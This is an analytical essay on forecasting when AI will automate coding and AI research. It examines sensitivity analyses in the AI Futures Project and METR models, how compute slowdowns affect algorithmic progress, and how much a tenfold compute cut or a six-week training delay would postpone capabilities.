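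Kokotajlo also doubted that the other inputs should stay the same when d is set to 1. An AI that can outperform people on coding tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Anyone who sets d to 1 must therefore mean something slightly different by "horizon", and should probably also change the horizon requirement, which a one-at-a-time analysis holds fixed.

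The case for a d below 1 rests partly on the same point. The group's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) argues that the horizon must grow faster than exponentially to become infinite at a finite level of effective compute. It adds that long tasks mostly require planning and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. The first argument is fairly convincing about the end of the curve but does little to show when the bend begins, and the group accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end. Lifland guesses, from personal experience of coding, that the bend becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. An input that can shift the forecast by two decades therefore rests mostly on intuition.

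### Five sliders for 33 inputs

Kwa counts 33 parameters in the model. Five have main sliders on the public website. The group chose these five because, in its own sensitivity analysis, they had the most influence on the Automated Coder date and the later rise to superintelligence. The rest are in an advanced panel, which also has checkboxes for switching off whole features of the model. The forecast changes about a second after a reader moves a slider.

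This format suits a reader who disagrees with one of the forecasters. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree with each other, and they publish separate results from separate settings. With the sliders, a reader can also see that very different assumptions lead to nearly the same date. In trials on the website, raising d to 0.99 gave January 2040, while leaving d alone and raising the present doubling time to 9.5 months gave December 2039. Raising the horizon requirement to its maximum could not delay the date that far by itself, as the first column of the table would suggest. Combining that maximum with a d of 0.95 gave July 2038, and adding a doubling time of six months gave August 2040.

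The sliders don't show which of these routes is likely. A reader can set d to 0.99 as easily as to 0.92, and the other sliders stay where they are either way. Many readers will probably move one slider, put it back and try the next, in effect carrying out a one-at-a-time analysis themselves.

The group's Monte Carlo simulation does include some dependence between inputs. The group specified a correlation between how fast AI improves at coding and how fast it improves at research taste, which affects what an early date implies. In 17% of all runs, each doubling of research speed after full automation takes at most 70% as long as the one before, producing a very fast rise to superintelligence. The share is about 35% among runs that reach a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder) in 2027. Moving the sliders until the date reads 2027 would not show this difference.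 Kokotajlo isn't sure that early dates and fast rises go together, because a late Automated Coder would arrive when companies had far more chips.

### titotal's criticism of the earlier model

The group's previous model, which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, did not give d a range. Doublings got easier in 45% of the runs, and d was exactly 0.9 in all of those. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the model, which included the fixed d among its complaints.

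titotal also pointed out that the date of the infinite horizon does not depend on the horizon today. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a d of 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. One reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

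The *Response* accepts the arithmetic but not the test. It argues that if doublings get easier as the horizon grows, an AI with a much shorter horizon is at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also raise the first doubling time. This is a reasonable answer, but it requires the two inputs to change together, and the model did not enforce that.

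In another test, titotal ran the model backwards. For past years, it implied that AI had made research slower than it would have been without AI, which is absurd. The group traced this to a bug. The model estimates how much AI speeds up research at points between the present (1.1 times) and the superhuman coder (8.5 times). The group had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, which gives 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier, which gives 3.06. Fixing this moved the median date about nine months later. This fix and other corrections, most of them prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A sensitivity analysis of the inputs would not have found the bug, because it was in a formula.

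titotal's broader objection was that METR's data, then 11 points, could not settle the shape of the curve. Two curves with three parameters each fitted the data about equally well, yet by 2030 one had an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The group agrees that many curves fit. It replies that people have to make decisions that depend on the date anyway, and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems right as a reason to build a model. It is a weaker reason to trust the date, since the authors chose the curve by argument and the data would have allowed others.

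### Kwa's version with eight inputs

Kwa's METR note is a response to the same problem. It drops the time horizon and models directly how much of AI research and development AI can do. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = σ( v · (log(C·S) − log E) )

In the first equation, S is the efficiency of algorithms and S′ the rate at which it grows. L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets L/(1 − f) of their labour. That is twice the original amount when AI does half the tasks and 100 times when it does 99%. The exponents α and ζ determine how much adding labour and compute speeds up research. A higher β means that research gets harder more quickly as algorithms improve.

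The second equation converts effective compute, C·S, into the automated share. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. Kwa describes the steepness, v, by its inverse, 1/v. Effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) for the share to rise from 50% to 73%, so a high 1/v means slow automation. The milestone is 99% because the share never reaches 100%.

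| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further progress, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Automated share f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Labour's share of the exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Algorithmic progress in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
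| Compute | 2.6 times a year until 2029, then slowing from 2 times in 2030 to 1.25 times in 2058 |

A rough calculation comes close to the full model's median. With 1/v and the starting share at the middle of their ranges, effective compute has to grow by 6.3 orders of magnitude to reach 99% automation. At the starting pace of 13-fold growth a year (5 × 2.6), that takes 5.7 years and ends in autumn 2031. The full model gives a median of late 2032 (or mid-2032, in another passage of the note). Its date is later because compute growth slows and research gets harder, and automation offsets only part of that slowdown.

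Kwa draws the inputs independently from triangular distributions, in which probability rises in a straight line to a peak and then falls in a straight line. The sensitivity chart improves on a tornado chart by showing the median date for each value of one input, with the others drawn at random. Because the draws are independent, every point on a curve is also a conditional forecast of the kind described earlier. Only 1/v and β matter much on this chart. Labour's share has little effect because labour (through automation) and compute both grow so fast that their relative weights make little difference.

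### Getting past 2036

Kwa concludes from the chart that the milestone comes after 2036 only if both 1/v and β are high. With β at 0.9, the median date is still 2034. Slow automation delays it to 2036 only when 1/v is above 3.6, so that effective compute must grow 37-fold to raise the share from 50% to 73%.

Kwa's chart cannot show how the two inputs combine, but the equations are short enough to solve for each pair of values. The table below gives approximate dates, with every other input at the middle of its range. Where the chart gives a comparable date, the two differ by no more than about a year.

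| Date of 99% automation | β = 0.4 | β = 0.65 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/v = 2.1 | mid-2029 | mid-2030 | late 2031 |
| 1/v = 2.85 | early 2031 | early 2033 | late 2034 |
| 1/v = 3.6 | late 2032 | late 2035 | early 2038 |

Raising β from 0.4 to 0.9 delays the date by a little over two years when automation is fast and by more than five when it is slow, because slow automation gives the growing difficulty of research more time to take effect. Judging by the table, Kwa's "both" is slightly too strong. With 1/v at 3.6 and β in the middle of its range, the date is already close to 2036, so a small delay from any other input is enough to move it past that year. The chart supports this, since the median at that value of 1/v is 2036 and half of those runs therefore end later.

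If the triangles are symmetrical, 1/v has about a 10% chance of being above 3.6, and β has about a 4% chance of being above 0.9. The chance of both, which is the bottom right corner, is 0.4% if the two are independent, as Kwa assumes, and 4% if they always move together.

Independence is harder to defend for the share of research tasks AI can do today and the speed of automation. Suppose AI could do 20% of research tasks in January 2025, and effective compute then grew 13-fold in a year. If the share in January 2026 was 50%, automation was fast and 1/v is about 1.9. If it was 37.5%, 1/v is about 2.9. If it was only 25%, 1/v is about 9, far outside Kwa's range. A forecaster who learned today's share would therefore learn a good deal about the speed of automation. Independent draws include many unlikely combinations, such as a high share today with very slow automation, which would mean the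 share was already high in January 2025.

### What the chart holds fixed

The last three inputs in Kwa's list have no ranges. Labour and compute each follow a single path over time, and algorithmic progress has a single starting rate, so every run uses the same paths and starting rate. A sensitivity chart covers only the inputs that the forecaster varies, so readers could mistake a missing input for one that doesn't matter.

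The same rough solution can be used to test two of the three. Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties, and Epoch AI's guess for the rate ranged from 2 to 50 times a year. Yet lowering the starting rate from 5 to 3 times a year delays the milestone by only about five months, because slower early progress leaves more of the easy improvements for later.

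Compute growth can matter as much as 1/v, the input with the steepest curve on the chart, even though the chart has no curve for compute. If compute grew by a factor of only 1.4 a year from 2029, roughly what cheaper chips alone would provide on a constant budget, the date would move from early 2033 to late 2035. Raising 1/v from 2.85 to 3.6 would cause an equally large delay.

The note's boldest statement is that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. Kwa describes a wall that begins with compute and labour growth slowing in about 2030. The forecast is therefore conditional on two inputs that the simulation does not vary. In a later discussion, Kwa agreed that the model's output implied more confidence than Kwa had overall.

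### A median run and the median of all runs

Forecasters often set every input to its median and run the model once. This gives a single trajectory that is easy to follow, but its date may differ from the simulation's median date.

Suppose a project has two steps, and each takes 1, 2 or 6 years with equal probability. The median for each step is 2 years, so setting both steps to their medians gives a total of 4 years. The nine equally likely combinations take 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is 7. The median is higher because one 6-year step is enough to delay the whole project, and five of the nine combinations include at least one. In the earlier example with c and a, the total at the medians matched the median total because both inputs and their sum had symmetrical distributions.

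The gap is small in Kwa's model. The run in the middle of the two-way table ends in early 2033, and the median of the simulation is late 2032. The gap was larger in the group's April 2025 model because an important input was a choice between curves. With median values for the numerical inputs, that model gave January 2027 if doublings got easier and September 2028 if they did not. The median of all runs was August 2027, which falls between the two. A choice between two curves has no midpoint, so a forecaster who shows a median run also has to say which curve it follows.

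The AI Futures Project's comparison of the old and new models begins with full distributions, then uses median runs to explain why the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project says it switches between the two for ease of explanation. The *Response* plots median runs of the old model next to trajectories from the middle of the simulation and finds them similar. That check is worth making before using one in place of the other.

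### Changing the model instead of the inputs

The group's explanation of that five-year shift is a kind of sensitivity analysis. It attributes about two years to a smaller speed-up from AI before full coding automation, one year to slower growth in compute and staff, one to treating experiment compute as a separate input to research, and one to new values for other inputs. Changes to the model's structure therefore account for roughly three of the five years. If the changes interact, the split also depends on the order in which the group made them. The group says that better modelling moved its views more than new data did. This is useful to know because the interval from a Monte Carlo simulation assumes that the model's structure is right.

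In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made part of this uncertainty visible. It now has three ways to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs:

- Time horizon, as before.
- Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.
- The yearly revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

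Each author assigns weights to the three methods, with the highest on uplift, and the model mixes the resulting distributions. They prefer uplift because the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder is easier to guess and the answer depends less on how the curve bends.

The advantage of the uplift method is that it replaces a question about the distant future with one about the present, which researchers can at least try to measure. A simple version assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is spring 2028. Raising the final uplift to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters much more. Lowering it to 1.04,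 Kokotajlo's rough lower bound from a METR study, lengthens the wait to 44 months, and raising it to 4, the average from a survey of Anthropic staff, shortens the wait to 13 months.

All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they did so "independently" and became slightly more confident, and the group calls the agreement a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. It is some evidence, because the revenue and uplift methods could have given different dates if the 125-year horizon had been a wild guess.

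But the methods are far from independent. They differ only in how they set the requirement, and all use the same paths for compute and labour and the same feedback loop. One author notes that the group had not updated those paths since December 2025 and that they now look too low. If so, all three dates are too late for the same reason. The estimates of uplift and revenue growth also both rely on figures from Anthropic. The same few people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results as they chose, but acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing values for the full one.

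Averaging three equally good forecasts would reduce the typical error by 42% if their errors were independent, but by only 11% if the errors had a correlation of 0.7. Nobody knows the correlation here, but it is probably high because the methods share so many parts. A stronger test would vary what the methods have in common, for example by running all three with slower compute growth. Kwa's model is a partial check. It has a simpler feedback loop and doesn't use time horizons, and it also gives dates in the early 2030s, but its compute path after 2030 approximates the AI Futures Project's.

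The third author's adjustments suggest that the agreement should be treated with some caution. Their settings gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but they thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

The August update also clarified that all the group's forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but some of the authors had been assuming there would be none.

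## Compute cuts and slowdowns: when algorithmic progress moves with compute

Forecasts that assume the fastest feasible development don't show how much a chip shortage, a fall in investment or a government cap would slow AI. To estimate that, a forecaster has to decide how fast algorithms would improve during the slowdown. In the invented example from the first section, compute and algorithms each add 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and the milestone is 4 orders of magnitude, or 4 years, away. If compute growth halves and algorithmic progress stays the same, the wait is 4/(0.25 + 0.5), or 5.3 years. If algorithmic progress halves too, the wait is 8 years. A forecaster can't determine which assumption is right from the past correlation between compute and algorithmic progress, because it doesn't show whether one drives the other.

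Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue for something close to the longer wait in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips.

### Why horizons would grow in proportion to compute

Their model has two equations. In the first, effective compute determines the time horizon H, with C for training compute and A for the efficiency of algorithms:

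H = F(A · C)

The other describes research, with X for the compute that goes into experiments and k for a constant:

A′ = k · A^(1 − β) · X^λ

This resembles Kwa's research equation, but without labour and with A in place of S. A higher λ means extra experiments speed up research more, and β again sets how quickly research gets harder.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, k · X^λ / A^β. More experiments raise it and past progress lowers it. Suppose X grows at a steady rate g_X. The top of the fraction then grows at λ · g_X and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. As long as the top grows faster, algorithmic progress accelerates, which makes the bottom grow faster too, until the two match. The growth rate of algorithms therefore settles at

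g_A = (λ/β) · g_X

Researchers can maintain a steady pace of progress if they get more chips every year, but they keep slowing down if the number of chips stays fixed.

Now let γ be the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. The horizon's growth rate is γ · (g_C + g_A). If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the same rate g, this becomes

g_H = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

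From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. Both can hold only if γ stayed constant, which makes F a power law: doubling effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor at any level. If that continues, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. (This is the case d = 1 in the AI Futures Model.)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take a λ/β of 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, algorithms contribute almost as much as compute, so the equal split in the invented example is fairly realistic.

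The derivation ignores the time that algorithmic progress takes to slow down. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of that adjustment at a matter of months, and somewhat longer during a slowdown. If λ and β are both 1 in the invented example, algorithmic progress is faster than the formula implies for a while, so the wait is 7.4 years instead of 8.

### What two model families can show

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share their algorithms and differ in compute. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

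The researchers had 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute, and inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They fitted a single slope to all the points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The points level off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, which left the largest models short of data. They therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, and the R² rose to 0.949.

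The researchers call this evidence limited because it comes from only two families. It is even weaker evidence about a slowdown, because comparing models that share algorithms can show how horizons respond to compute, but not whether fewer experiments would slow the search for better algorithms. They assume that link in their research equation. The historical trends don't settle the question either, because horizon and compute would both have grown steadily even if algorithms had improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to compute. In that case, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only about a quarter.

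### A projection from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute for 2018 to 2025 and extended it to 2030 using the company's spending projections, as reported by The Information. After 2030, they held growth at the final year's rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies.

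The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI reaches any given horizon later, so more of the distance is left when the slowdown begins. If growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone that was one year away takes three years, and one that was three years away takes nine. The delays are two and six years, so an estimate of the delay from a slowdown means little without a specified milestone.

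The length of the delay also depends on the shape of F. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the fit improved slightly (to 0.972), and the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. If doublings get easier instead, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect, the delays are shorter than in the main projection.

In 2025 Epoch AI gave a reason to expect such a slowdown. It estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result, because the company has to build data centres, then power plants, and eventually chip factories. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Epoch AI also expected the compute shortage to make new algorithms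 harder to find, so compute and algorithmic progress would both grow slowly in this joint scenario.

Training and experiments need not slow together, however. Epoch AI thought that companies could keep multiplying training compute by five for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, which leaves room for such a shift. The size of training runs would then show no slowdown at first, even though experiments were already getting scarcer.

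### Does research labour matter?

The main model leaves out researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues include them, giving labour 67% of the weight in research and experiments 33%. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The result barely changes because OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of only 1.6 a year, too little to make up for much of the lost compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues also note that the same investment pays for both compute and staff, and if both slow together, the cut returns to 50%.

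AI systems that do research could increase labour much faster than hiring does. If effective labour grew as fast as compute, and carried on when compute slowed, the same weights would give a fall of 34%.

The weights are themselves uncertain. Kwa's model gives labour between 12% and 35%, about the reverse of the appendix. Fixed weights may also be the wrong form, since a hundred researchers sharing one chip would presumably spend most of their time waiting for it. Economists allow for this with a parameter ρ that measures how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights, the pace of research is

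R = (½ · X^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is below zero and experiment compute X stays fixed, extra labour L can raise the pace only up to a ceiling. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root of X · L, which has no ceiling. The table gives the pace as labour increases with compute fixed, starting from 1.

| | 12 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.4 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
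| ρ = −0.2 | 3.0 | 10 | 32 |
| ρ = 0 | 3.5 | 32 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI took a value of −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing and concluded that AI could not speed up its own development for long without more chips. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) responds that manufacturing studies compare firms or periods in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while the argument about AI extends the result over several orders of magnitude. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In addition, better algorithms let a fixed number of chips run more experiments.

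A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. Davidson points out that companies have been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This seems a good answer to the strict version of the objection. Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, partly because a ceiling of six times today's pace seemed implausibly low for unlimited superhuman researchers. That is an intuition, and Davidson allows that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. The essay gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

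The disagreement is hard to settle with today's data because the table's three rows are close together in the first column and separate only once labour has grown far beyond anything yet seen. When ρ is negative, compute also becomes more important as labour grows. At ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour raises compute's weight in research from 50% to 80%. The compute-only model of Whitfill and colleagues might therefore become more accurate as AI takes over research.

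Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that for AI to sustain its own acceleration with no growth in compute or human labour, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising. On these figures, progress would still slow if compute stopped growing.

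### METR's findings at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with access to unreleased models and internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

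The compute-only model would not have predicted this. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, and training compute grew no faster than before, the rate of algorithmic progress must have roughly tripled for the total rate to double. The finding covers only training compute, so growth in experiment compute might have sped up. Otherwise the extra progress came from something the model omits, and AI labour is the obvious candidate.

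Research done by AI systems still needs chips, though, because those systems run on them. In the invented example, tripling algorithmic progress to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year shortens the wait for the milestone from 4 years to 2. Halving compute growth alone then delays the milestone by less than four months, while halving algorithmic progress as well delays it by two years. The more algorithms contribute, the more the forecast effect of a compute cut depends on whether algorithmic progress needs compute.

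METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would be a major bottleneck over the following 12 months. Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forecast is also for a company whose compute keeps growing, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if compute were cut.

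The estimated speed-up also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across alternative analyses, and 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

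The blogger Nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models had only one such acceleration, about a year later. It could therefore be a delayed result of the same change, the move to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, AI systems that do research contributed less to it, and there is less reason to expect the pace to double again as those systems improve.

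Whitfill and colleagues started from a horizon doubling time of seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon of recent models has doubled about every 3.5 months. This weakens the argument for a constant γ, which relied on steady growth in both compute and horizons. Either horizons now respond more strongly to effective compute, or algorithmic progress has sped up without a matching rise in compute growth.

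### The jump in pretraining performance

Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell seven times faster after February 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, so it may not be further evidence that AI is replacing compute as the source of progress.

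The break could also have a more ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once the company solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and compute within a few months. gw doesn't claim to know this, but treats it as the default explanation until someone offers a better one. It fits the observation in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

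If gw is right, compute and algorithmic improvements arrived together because the same problem had held up both until it was fixed. The two would then be strongly correlated even though neither caused the other. The slope since February would also be a poor guide to the future, because it would reflect the company clearing a backlog, which it can do only once.

Capability can also rise while loss barely changes. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives nearly identical losses for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, between 0.902 and 0.904. Their scores on Anthropic's capability index were 127, 142.5 and 149. Reinforcement learning after pretraining accounts for much of the difference. According to the report, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, so record-sized training runs probably contributed little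 to Anthropic's recent gains. A forecaster would have missed these gains by measuring only pretraining, or attributed them all to algorithms by measuring only the size of the final run.

### Algorithms that need scale

Compute affects algorithmic progress through research, but also more directly, because some algorithms give a larger advantage in larger training runs. The main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarises experiments from a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. At 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute to match a transformer. At 10^17 FLOP it needed 28 times as much, and the researchers extrapolated to 91 times at the scale of the first transformers in 2017.

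Between the two measured points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the transformer's advantage over LSTMs by about 2.2, or a third of an order of magnitude. If a company already using transformers raised its training compute by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, its algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs would be 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, even without any new algorithms. This part of algorithmic progress stops as soon as compute stops growing.

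The paper estimates that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient from 2017 to 2025, given how much training runs actually grew. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold. The first gain means efficiency doubled about every 7 months, or grew by 0.54 orders of magnitude a year, while the second means it doubled about every 13 months, or grew by 0.27. Holding compute constant therefore removes nearly half of the apparent algorithmic progress, measured in orders of magnitude. In the invented example, the wait is 8 years if compute is frozen and algorithms keep improving by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. If algorithmic progress also halves, roughly as these estimates suggest, the wait is 16 years.

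The definition of effective compute assumes an efficiency factor that is the same at every scale, so it becomes unclear when the factor grows with the size of the run. The same gain is then due to both compute and algorithms, because it requires both the larger run and the transformer. A sensitivity analysis that lowers compute but holds algorithms at their central value still counts gains that the smaller runs could not have delivered.

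Forethought thinks this could raise or lower forecasts of progress in a world with constant compute. The slower historical rate is a reason to expect less progress. But if each new scale makes new kinds of algorithm useful, the past is a poor guide to what researchers would find with today's much larger supply of chips.

The link between algorithmic progress and compute also affects proposals to limit compute. One draft treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict algorithm research, because the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, five years of research would make a capped run as useful as one 243 times larger. If progress were half as fast, measured in orders of magnitude, the factor would be about 16, so the cap would hold back capability for longer without the ban on research. However, the evidence comes from pretraining. Forethought suspects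 that reinforcement learning also needs scale to work well, but found no clean measurement.

### A tenfold cut

In 2026 the AI Futures Project examined a much sharper change, in which a company suddenly loses nine-tenths of its research compute and cuts experiments, final training runs and the chips that run its AI researchers equally. The difficulty is how to count the compute the company has already spent.

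In the project's usual model, effective compute is the company's accumulated training compute times today's algorithmic efficiency. If a forecaster cuts that accumulated stock to a tenth, the company's best model immediately loses an order of magnitude of effective compute, even though in reality the company still has the model and can keep training it. If the forecaster instead keeps the stock and cuts only later additions, every new algorithm also makes past years' compute more effective, as if the company could rerun all its old training without using more compute. The project judged that the first method overestimates the slowdown and the second underestimates it.

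It therefore applied new algorithms only to new compute. If M is the effective compute already in the best model and P is the computing power that goes into training each year,

M′ = A · P

A better algorithm raises the value of the next FLOP but not of earlier ones. The choice matters a lot in the invented example if compute stops growing at the cut and algorithms still improve by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

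| Years needed to gain | 0.5 orders of magnitude | 4 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| No cut, compute keeps growing | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Stock cut to a tenth and held there | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Stock kept, later additions cut to a tenth | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| New algorithms act on a tenth of the flow | 2.1 | 9.4 |

The three methods give results that differ by a factor of three for a nearby milestone but are much closer for a distant one, because the compute spent before the cut matters less the further away the milestone is.

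The last row still understates the harm because it assumes the cut doesn't affect algorithmic progress. If the company froze its compute instead of cutting it, the distant milestone would take 7.4 years, so the cut itself adds 2 years. It would also add 2 years to a milestone twice as far away, because better algorithms need to make up for the lost factor of ten only once. The cut would slow progress by a lasting factor only if it also slowed algorithmic progress.

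The research equation from earlier gives that factor. Compare a company with frozen compute to one with a tenth as much, also frozen, when both have reached the same M. Once each has settled into a steady pace, call the smaller company N times slower. The pace is A · P / M, so with a tenth of P the smaller company must have 10/N times the algorithmic efficiency. Research is harder at that level by a factor of (10/N)^β, and having a tenth of the experiments slows it by a further 10^λ. Multiplying the two and solving for N gives

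N = 10^((λ + β)/(1 + β))

If ideas get harder to find very quickly (a very high β), the smaller company is the full ten times slower. If they hardly get harder at all, only the loss of experiments matters and N is 10^λ. N is 5.9 if β is 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, and λ/β is 0.95, the value Whitfill and colleagues use.

The AI Futures Project ran the calculation with distributions for its inputs and got a median slowdown of about 6 times, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve today. The result also depends on how strongly research relies on experiments, an input the project set by polling AI researchers. If two-thirds of λ belonged to labour that survived the cut, the formula would give a slowdown of only 3.3 times. The company the project models would not get this smaller slowdown, because it also loses nine-tenths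 of its AI researchers.

The project compares a company whose compute is cut with one whose compute and labour stay fixed from the moment of the cut. The cut would look worse against a company that kept growing as companies do now. According to the project, a real cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than it estimates, because the calculation assumes a company can keep improving one model forever. Some advances require training a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

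### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the delay.

The tenfold cut permanently removes chips, experiments and AI researchers all at once. The delay postpones one training run, and Anthropic said that smaller-scale research would continue. Experiments therefore kept improving algorithms, with help from existing models, and the company could use the chips it had set aside for the run. At the invented example's rate, six weeks of algorithmic progress would make the postponed run about 14% more efficient when it started, and six weeks of growth in chips would add about as much again.

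Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with its research. Later models depend on the algorithms and chips available when the company trains them, and the delay barely changes either. If Anthropic had also halted experiments for those six weeks, it would probably have lost far more than three days, even if the press had described the pause the same way.

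## The OECD and the International Energy Agency: scenarios without probabilities

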